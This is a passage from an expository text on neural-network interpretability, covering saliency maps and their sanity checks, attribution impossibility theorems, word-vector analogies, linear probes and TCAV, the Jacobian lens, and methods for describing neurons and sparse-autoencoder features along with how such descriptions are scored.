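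Even valid axioms leave a choice between attribution methods. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ alone limits the output. The Shapley method gives each input half the credit. It averages a feature's effect over every order in which features could switch from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sundararajan and colleagues called preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, builds on the Shapley calculation.

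### Finding objects and shortcuts

Saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million photographs labelled only with the names of objects. To locate an object, they treated the top 5% of pixels in its saliency map as part of it and the bottom 30% as background, then used colour to work out the rest of the outline. In a 2013 competition, a program could make five guesses per image and succeeded if one of them had both the right name and a sufficiently accurate box. Their method failed on 46.4% of images. The winner, which had learned from boxes drawn by people, failed on 29.9%, but the Simonyan team's entry from the previous year had also used such boxes and failed on 50.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues later compared Grad-CAM with the gradient method on one network, VGG-16, and found errors of 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 51.5% for the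 gradient method.

Maps can expose a wrong reason behind a right answer, which is more useful to an assessor. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep network with an older design, the Fisher-vector classifier, on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher-vector classifier applies a linear rule to a summary of small image patches. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector classifier.

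The team made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and distributes it back through the layers in proportion to each neuron's contribution. The deep network's maps centred on the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. This classifier no longer recognised a horse when the researchers removed the tag from the photograph, and it classified a sports car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto the picture. Nobody had noticed the tag in the benchmark for almost a decade.

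The deep network also had a shortcut. The researchers missed it when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes, and found it only after they used a program to sort the maps into groups with similar patterns. One group of aeroplane images had high scores at the borders, where software had padded the photographs to make them square. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain sky at the edge, so the padding had become a clue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

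Selvaraju and colleagues also used a map to repair a classifier. They trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It reached only 82% accuracy in testing, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers counted the people in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

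### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output layer back to the input, and made new maps at every step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images.

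Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, produced nearly the same picture after the weights were randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Both looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had done best in the earlier tests with people, who could tell which of two objects its map referred to in 61% of cases, against 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

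Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had become random, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the photograph shows through. But the signs of the scores changed, and the rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The scores therefore depended on the network, though a person looking at the picture could easily have missed that.

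*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended the older methods by showing that the test's result depends on the images. If a photograph contains only a single bird, a map has few other places to highlight. The paper combined several objects in one image and trained networks on tasks where only one of them determined the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore doesn't prove that a method is useless. However, the experimenters could check the maps because they knew which object mattered, which someone assessing a map of an ordinary photograph usually doesn't know.

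Newer methods also pass the original test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the scores from its method, WAM, become much less similar to the originals as more layers of the network are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) redesigns the classifier itself to show what each image patch contributed, and its maps also change when the weights do. Passing the test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

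### A comparison with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods on ten findings, including fluid around the lungs and medical devices such as tubes. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test X-rays. A separate group of radiologists did the same, to show how closely experts agree. The main comparison covered only images in which the network had detected the finding, so that the network's wrong diagnoses would not count against the maps.

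Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven. On average, its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower than the second group of radiologists achieved. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose, and 65.9% less often for lung lesions. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and lung tissue filled with fluid.

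The most puzzling results are for medical devices, which the network detected almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, even though the map's highest-scoring pixel lay on a device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues pointed out that the network or the saliency method could be responsible. If the network recognises a device by something else in the image, an accurate map should miss the device. The study therefore shows that doctors can't rely on these maps to locate disease, but it doesn't establish how accurately the maps show what the network used.

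### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined two practical questions. Would a higher income improve an applicant's chance of a loan? Does a watermark on an X-ray affect the diagnosis? In both cases the user wants to know how the output responds when a feature changes near its present value. They treated the user's conclusion as a statistical test between two possible behaviours, with sensitivity and specificity as the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each. Someone who ignores the network and tosses a coin gets rates that add up to 1. Under the theorem's assumptions, no test that uses only the attribution can do better:

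```
specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity
```

The theorem assumes that the method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. The baseline must also include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The set of possible networks must be rich enough to combine any behaviour in question near the input with simple bends elsewhere, and ReLU networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

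A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Any method that satisfies completeness must give that input an attribution of f(x) − f(x′). Suppose network A rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, while network B rises to 2 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of x′ = 0, the attribution at x = 1 is 1 for both networks, but a small increase in x raises A's output and lowers B's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

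This is a worst case over all the networks the user considers possible, so it doesn't imply that every map is wrong. Networks from ordinary training might be easier to interpret. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and two related methods did clearly better on some tabular datasets, but on images, where each pixel counted as a feature, no method did much better than chance.

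The theorem doesn't cover every method or model. A gradient correctly identifies whether a sufficiently small change matters, and complete and linear methods work on linear models. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, which is not complete, but it does apply to any newer method that is both complete and linear, regardless of its algorithm. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) also proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

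Bilodeau and colleagues recommended testing the network directly, by changing its input and running it again. They calculated how many runs this takes for a network whose output can't change faster than its input. With ten features that vary together, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features can move the output by 1%. By the same formula, one feature needs about five runs, and a hundred features need more than 10⁴⁰. The method is therefore practical once someone suspects a particular feature or can edit a whole region at once, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the copyright tag.

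*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked by computer in the language Lean, that no ranking of features can be faithful to the network, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Stable means that the ranking stays the same when the network is retrained, and complete means that it puts every feature in order. If nearly all red objects in the training photographs are octagons, for example, one network may learn to use colour and a retrained one shape, with equal accuracy. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is wrong about at least one of them, unless it leaves the two features tied. An assessor who approves a network on the basis of its feature ranking should therefore repeat the analysis after retraining.

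### From a map to a finding

An assessor can use a map to decide what to test. For the worn stop sign that the toy network missed, with inputs (1, 0.7, 1), integrated gradients from zero gives about 0.32 for redness, 0.58 for eight-sidedness and −0.5 for the background. This suggests that the bright sky lowered the score. The assessor can test this by darkening the background and running the network again. The network then recognises the sign, as it did when the auditor reset the background neuron, and this result doesn't depend on how importance is defined.

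A map that looks right is weaker evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The Grad-CAM maps for "dog" and "cat" still highlighted the correct animals. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a map for "cat" can highlight the cat correctly when the network assigns almost no probability to "cat".

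A score of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant either. In the last row of the table above, redness scores zero, yet lowering it to 0.3 would make the network miss the sign. You need a verifier to prove that some pixels determine the answer regardless of the other pixels' values.

Agreement between several methods doesn't help much either. Schuster and Boge (2025) argue in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that the methods may all give the same wrong explanation, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. They say agreement should count as support only after each method has given consistent results in related cases. Agreement is especially weak evidence when the methods share axioms, because that alone tends to make them agree.

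A saliency map also doesn't identify which feature the network responded to. Grad-CAM highlighted the faces and hair of doctors and nurses, and the researchers inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The same heatmap would also be consistent with a network that responded to hair length, make-up or surgical caps.

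## Word analogies and concepts as directions

To find out which feature a network responded to, researchers have to examine its activations as well as its input. Word vectors are the simplest place to start. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a small network learns for each word by predicting which other words occur near it in a large collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "France" and "Italy", end up with similar lists. By 2013 researchers had noticed that these lists also seemed to encode relations between words as directions. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led to "queen".

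### The analogy test

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned this observation into a test. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes a new vector and looks for the word whose vector points most nearly in the same direction. It measures this by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

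```
x = king − man + woman
cos(x, v) = (x · v) / (|x| |v|)
```

The test set had 19,544 questions in 14 categories. Five covered facts and meanings, such as capitals, currencies and male and female words, and nine covered grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer counted only if it was exactly the expected word, so synonyms were marked wrong. The best network learned 1,000 numbers per word from six billion words of news. It answered 66.1% of the questions about facts and meanings and 65.1% of those about grammar correctly, whereas random guesses from its large vocabulary would almost never have been right.

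These averages hide large differences between categories. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, scored each category separately, using vectors learned from web pages and Wikipedia, and found accuracies from 13% to 90%. Accuracy was highest for well-known capitals and low for currencies and adverbs such as "amazingly". The categories also differ in size. One list of world capitals supplies 23% of all questions, while male and female pairs such as "king" and "queen" supply under 3%.

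### The rule that bars the question's own words

Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in passing that their search discards the words in the question. Four made-up vectors show how much can depend on this:

```
man   = (1, 0,    0.2)        king  = (1, 1,    0.2)
woman = (1, 0,   −0.2)        queen = (1, 0.6, −0.5)

x = king − man + woman = (1, 1, −0.2)
```

| Word | Cosine with x |
|---|---|
| king | 0.961 |
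| queen | 0.938 |
| woman | 0.714 |
| man | 0.659 |

The word nearest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "king", and the method returns "queen" only because its rule excludes "king". The difference between "woman" and "man" is so small that adding it to "king" hardly changes the vector. "Queen" is also closer to "king" than "man" or "woman" is, so a program that skipped the arithmetic would give the same answer.

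Linzen found this pattern in real vectors. When he allowed the words in the question as answers, the nearest word was the starting word, here "king", in 93% of cases, and the word in the place of "woman" in another 5%. For plurals, skipping the arithmetic and taking the nearest neighbour of the singular gave the right answer 70% of the time. Moving in the opposite direction, away from the plural, still gave the right answer 45% of the time.

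He also reversed the questions. If a relation is a consistent direction, following it backwards should work equally well, but average accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. For American cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, partly because a state has many cities. That explanation doesn't apply to well-known capitals, where accuracy fell from 90% to 53%. The arithmetic did contribute something, since the full method beat the nearest-neighbour shortcut in every category, by 36 points on average.

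Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the analogy test on widely used vectors from Google News. Accuracy was 74% with the rule that the answer can't be a word from the question, and 21% without it. They were mainly concerned with the use of analogies as evidence of prejudice. In a well-known example, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" produced "homemaker", but without the rule the answer is "computer programmer". "Man is to doctor as woman is to" gives "gynecologist" with the rule and "doctor" without it. Since the rule excludes "doctor", getting a different answer doesn't show that the vectors are biased.

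Nissim and colleagues also found that another team had published "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" as evidence of racial bias after accidentally entering the question the wrong way round. The vectors had produced the reverse, "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and colleagues accepted that word vectors contain human prejudices but thought other methods measured them better.

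Even with the rule, the directions are irregular. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) used a harder set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy was 59% for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 26% for facts about the world, and 8% for derived words such as "mad" and "madness". They also tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs of verbs with and without "re-", and only "apply" and "reapply" worked. "Tell" and "retell" led to "betrothed", and "invest" and "reinvest" led to "marries". The start and the target were the same each time, so the ten differences must have pointed in different directions.

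Word vectors can encode a relation even when the analogy arithmetic fails. In tests by Rogers and colleagues, a method that trains a classifier on many examples of a relation was much more accurate than the arithmetic. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) measured the directions without the nearest-word search and found that several standard sets of vectors encode relations consistently, though the effect is weak. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the difference vectors of word pairs that share a relation as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more alike than those of unrelated pairs.

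### When an analogy has to hold

Several theorems give conditions under which the arithmetic must work. They use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

```
PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]
```

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced negative sampling, a training method in which the network learns to distinguish pairs of words that occurred together from random pairs. The network learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its use as context. In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved that training reaches its optimum when the product of a word vector and a context vector equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, minus a constant. Word vectors are therefore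 a compressed table of which words occur together.

In the uncompressed table, each word has a row with one PMI value for every context word c. The row for "queen" equals king − man + woman exactly when this holds for every c:

```
p(c | king) / p(c | queen) = p(c | man) / p(c | woman)
```

Suppose that "his" makes up 4% of the words near "king", 1% near "queen", 8% near "man" and 2% near "woman". The ratio is 4 for both "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", so the entry for "his" differs by log 4, about 1.39, within each pair. If the two ratios are also equal for every other context word, the analogy is exact.

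Real text only approximates this. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives the remaining error. The analogy is accurate if "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together, meaning that the same words surround both pairs. Other error terms reflect how strongly the words within each pair depend on each other. The theorem also assumes that the compression roughly preserves addition and that the words in each pair sometimes occur together.

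Fournier and Dunbar tested these conditions on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the required pairs ever occurred within the same five-word window, yet vectors trained with that window solved analogies about as well as expected. When a required pair did occur together, millions of other pairs were typically better paraphrases. The theorem may be correct, but it doesn't explain why analogies succeed in practice.

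*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) starts from a variant of PMI and requires, among other things, that the four word vectors in an analogy lie in one plane. Fournier and Dunbar thought this unlikely because the differences between the vectors are so far from parallel. A revised version of the paper states assumptions that its proofs need.

A newer theory has more natural conditions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats a word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, each of which affects the surrounding words independently of the others. Under this assumption, the ratios match and analogies between PMI vectors are exact, however strong each attribute's effect is. In simulations, the analogies still held with random noise and with most of the vocabulary removed. Real words fit this model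 less neatly, since "queen", as Rogers and colleagues point out, also appears in texts about a rock band.

All these theorems are conditional in the way Russell and colleagues described for verification. They prove that if the text has certain statistics, the vectors satisfy an equation, but they prove nothing about the world the text describes. If someone swapped "Canberra" and "Sydney" throughout the training text, the conditions would hold just as well, and the arithmetic would give Sydney as the capital of Australia.

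Word vectors learned from ordinary text also give false answers. Mikolov and colleagues published examples in which the pattern "copper" to "Cu" led from "uranium" to "plutonium", and the pattern "Microsoft" to "Ballmer", its chief executive at the time, led from "Google" to "Yahoo". Both wrong answers are words found in the same kind of text as "uranium" and "Google". Rogers and colleagues add that analogy isn't a valid rule of inference for people either. Mars resembles Earth in several ways, but it doesn't follow that Mars supports life.

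### Probes and concept activation vectors

In a deep network, the activation for a word changes with its context, so researchers look for directions in activations instead of in a fixed table of word vectors. The usual tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as words marked as nouns or verbs. If it does well on new examples, they conclude that the activations encode the labelled property along a direction.

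A probe can also succeed by memorising. To test for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave every word an arbitrary label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them has learned them itself. For example, 97% accuracy on parts of speech would be weak evidence that the network represents them if the same kind of probe reached 92% on arbitrary labels, and much stronger evidence if it reached only 70%.

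Even a probe that passes this check doesn't reveal whether the property affects the output. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues at Google proposed a method that does look at the output, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier separates their activations in one layer, and the direction v from the random pictures towards the striped ones represents the concept. The program then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score:

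```
S(image)   = (gradient of the class score with respect to the activation) · v
TCAV score = share of the class's images for which S is positive
```

The user repeats this with further random sets and rejects the concept if its scores don't differ reliably from those of random directions.

In the stop-sign network, suppose the concept pictures show red objects against bright skies and the comparison pictures show the same objects against dark skies. Only h2 differs between the two sets, so v is (0, 1). Since y = 2·h1 − h2, S is −1 for every stop sign and the TCAV score is 0, so a brighter background always lowers y. The method shares two weaknesses with earlier ones. First, if all the striped pictures also contain grass, v may represent grass instead of stripes. Second, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

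The linear representation hypothesis is the broader assumption that networks encode concepts as directions. In 2023 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch distinguished three versions of it. In the first, a concept is a consistent difference between pairs of words, as in the analogies. In the second, it is something a linear probe can measure. In the third, it is a direction that researchers can add to an activation to change that concept in the output and nothing else. They proved that the versions are connected under certain conditions, but experimenters still have to test each one for a particular network. The hypothesis also has exceptions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent.

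### The J-lens

Probes and TCAV require the user to choose a concept and collect examples of it. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead produces a direction for every entry in a language model's vocabulary. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026).

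A language model passes a vector through its layers for each position in the text. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns this vector into a score for each possible next word or word fragment. The J-lens estimates how a small change to the vector h at an earlier layer would alter the final vectors at that position and all later ones. It averages these effects over 1,000 texts and applies the average J to a new activation:

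```
J           = average of ∂h_final / ∂h
word scores = softmax( W · norm(J h) )
```

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The average removes effects specific to one text, leaving the words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

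The word list is an approximation. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe J as a local linear estimate of everything the later layers do and find that it mainly predicts words in the near future. Informal experiments on open models suggest the same, though an AI agent ran most of them for someone outside the field. Elie reports in *J-space, open models* that at most a quarter of a nudge's immediate effect reaches even the next position. Still, the directions may not be specific to one model. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the directions in language and vision models approximately match after a rotation.

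Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. They claim that the model can report the information in these representations and reason with it, while most of its other processing does not use it. This is a claim about function, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

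### Reading a direction and testing its use

A probe can read a concept from a direction that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the stop-sign network had a third hidden neuron, h3 = x3, with a weight of zero in the output. A probe could read the brightness of the background from h3 perfectly, but changing h3 would never alter the answer. Researchers therefore test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation, as Huang and colleagues did with the "year" neuron in GPT-2 XL.

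Gurnee and colleagues did this by swapping concepts. If "spider" were the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" were (0, 1, 0), the swap would turn an activation of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) into (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). Swapping "spider" and "ant" changed the model's answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The model apparently computed the animal before the answer, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some "6".

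The same test shows that the model relied mainly on a small part of what an ordinary probe picked up. For 90 questions, the team built a probe direction for the unspoken step by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They then split the direction into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the J-lens part from changing in response.

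Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish, and the name of the language was about equally readable in all four kinds of task. Replacing the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. It also changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the model had to name a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Both tasks require knowing the language, so the model must also encode the language somewhere that the swap didn't reach.

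The model can also use information that the J-lens doesn't show. When it continued text wrapped at a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So an assessor can't conclude that the model isn't using a concept just because the lens doesn't show it. Gurnee and colleagues also note that the basic lens covers only concepts with a single vocabulary entry and that its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

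A failed swap can also have more than one explanation. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and number words. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps of number words did badly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because its directions for them differ from those the lens found.

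A successful swap is good evidence that the model uses a direction on the prompts tested, but the model may not use it on other prompts. A direction is more precise than a description in English, because a program can calculate how far any activation points along it. Probes, TCAV and the J-lens all start from concepts or words that people already have. To find features that nobody has named, researchers use other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from the activations.

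## Describing neurons and features in words

To describe a unit (a neuron or a direction), researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model writes down what those inputs have in common. A second person or model then uses the description, without seeing the activations, to predict how strongly the unit will respond to other inputs. A program compares these predictions with the real values.

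The comparison is usually a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guesses. Take the neuron h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from the stop-sign network. Suppose a describer has seen only the two stop signs in this table and can't decide between "red" and "red and eight-sided":

| Photograph | h1 | Predicted from "red" | Predicted from "red and eight-sided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New stop sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
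| Worn stop sign | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Red ball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Green octagon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with h1** | | 0.65 | 0.98 |

The two descriptions differ only on the red ball, so a test without one would have rated them equal. The better description still scores below 1 because nothing in it implies that a worn sign activates the neuron less.

### From labelled images to GPT-4

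Network Dissection (David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a fixed list of concepts instead of a describer. The team assembled 63,305 images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and dogs, mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter in an image network, a program marked the regions where the filter's response was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the labelled regions for every concept. The score was the intersection over union (IoU), the area both regions share divided by the area at least one of them covers.

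A filter counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if a filter marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 100 pixels, and the two overlap in 8, the IoU is 8/192, or 0.042. The filter then counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marked were not lamps. Still, the team found that far more single neurons matched a concept than did random mixtures of the same layer's neurons, even though the mixtures contain the same information.

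Language models can describe features that a fixed list leaves out. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received text excerpts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) and wrote a short description. In a separate run, it used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of other excerpts. More than 1,000 descriptions, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8 on how well the predicted activations matched the real ones. Cammarata, who helped start the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Huang and colleagues found that even the best-scoring descriptions had poor precision and recall.

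### Sparse autoencoders and what they lose

Results like these turned many researchers away from neurons. If superposition spreads each feature across several neurons, researchers need to describe directions instead, and they have to find those directions first. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, treated finding them as a dictionary learning problem. It assumed that each activation is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons. The researchers tried this on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons, and a rater scored samples of neurons and dictionary entries from 0 to 14. The median dictionary entry scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

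The network that learns the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use a common version:

```
h    = TopK( W_enc (a − b) )     keep the K largest entries, set the rest to 0
â    = W_dec h
loss = |a − â|²
```

Here a is an activation of the original network and â is its reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space, and h gives the strength of each entry for this input. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b until the reconstructions are close to the originals. The limit of K active entries prevents the autoencoder from simply copying its input. Because training uses no labels, the entries come without descriptions, and researchers add these afterwards with the same procedure as for neurons.

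Descriptions generally fit autoencoder features better than they fit neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, describes autoencoder features from two open models and finds them much more interpretable than neurons, even when compared with only the most active neurons in each layer.

For image networks, the benefit of using an autoencoder depends on the network's design. Yamauchi and colleagues picked the six units that contributed most to a classification and generated an image that strongly activates them. If the units capture what the classifier used, the classifier should assign the generated image to the same class as the original. For a vision transformer, the classes matched for 11% of images with neurons and 99% with autoencoder entries. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they matched for 92%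 with neurons and 83% with autoencoder entries.

An autoencoder also loses part of every activation, and a small loss can change the network's answer. Suppose the hidden layer of the stop-sign network produces (0.4, 0.35). Then y is 0.45 and the network doesn't report a stop sign. An autoencoder with one entry per neuron and K = 1 would return (0.4, 0), which would raise y to 0.8 and make the network report a stop sign.

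Inserting autoencoders considerably damaged large models' predictions, at least in 2024. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a language model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer typically predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. OpenAI reported a figure of about a tenth for its own autoencoder with 16 million entries, trained on GPT-4. Bushnaq added that many readers underestimated the problem because papers reported the change in loss, the model's error in predicting text, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when it is already low. Even a perfect description of every dictionary entry would therefore leave out whatever the autoencoder dropped.

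### What a description score measures

Researchers have scored descriptions in many ways, and some scores reward bad descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
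| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on all dogs and cats and nothing else, the description "animal" has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision. In the most common human evaluation, raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits. This measures only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also points out, so vague descriptions score well.

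Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests. In one, they randomly deleted half of the correct labels for a concept, and in the other, they added wrong labels. A reliable metric's score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it as Bills and colleagues had, on a sample of the most activating excerpts and some random ones. Such a sample contains few inputs that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive.

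CoSy, a benchmark that Laura Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't require choosing a test collection. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, and the benchmark checks whether they activate the neuron more than control pictures do. This can expose a description that fits only the photographs it came from. But CoSy's two measures, a version of the AUC and the difference in mean activation, are not among the five that passed. They might mislead because pictures of dogs would activate the pet neuron every time, so "dog" would look like an excellent description even though it is too narrow.

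Test sets can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions and their scores. One of its tests, called fuzzing, shows a language model a short text with some tokens marked and asks whether the marked tokens fit the description. The software had cropped the examples around the strongest activation, which fell on the middle token in 91.3% of the examples where the feature was active. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. When Chen placed the marks on inactive examples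 at random, the rule still scored 0.880.

In the data from Bills and colleagues, the order of the excerpts gives a different clue to the activations, because each file lists the most activating excerpts first. On a sample of 400 neurons, GPT-4's simulations had a correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and none in the rest had a correlation of 0.227, though Chen devised the rule after seeing the data.

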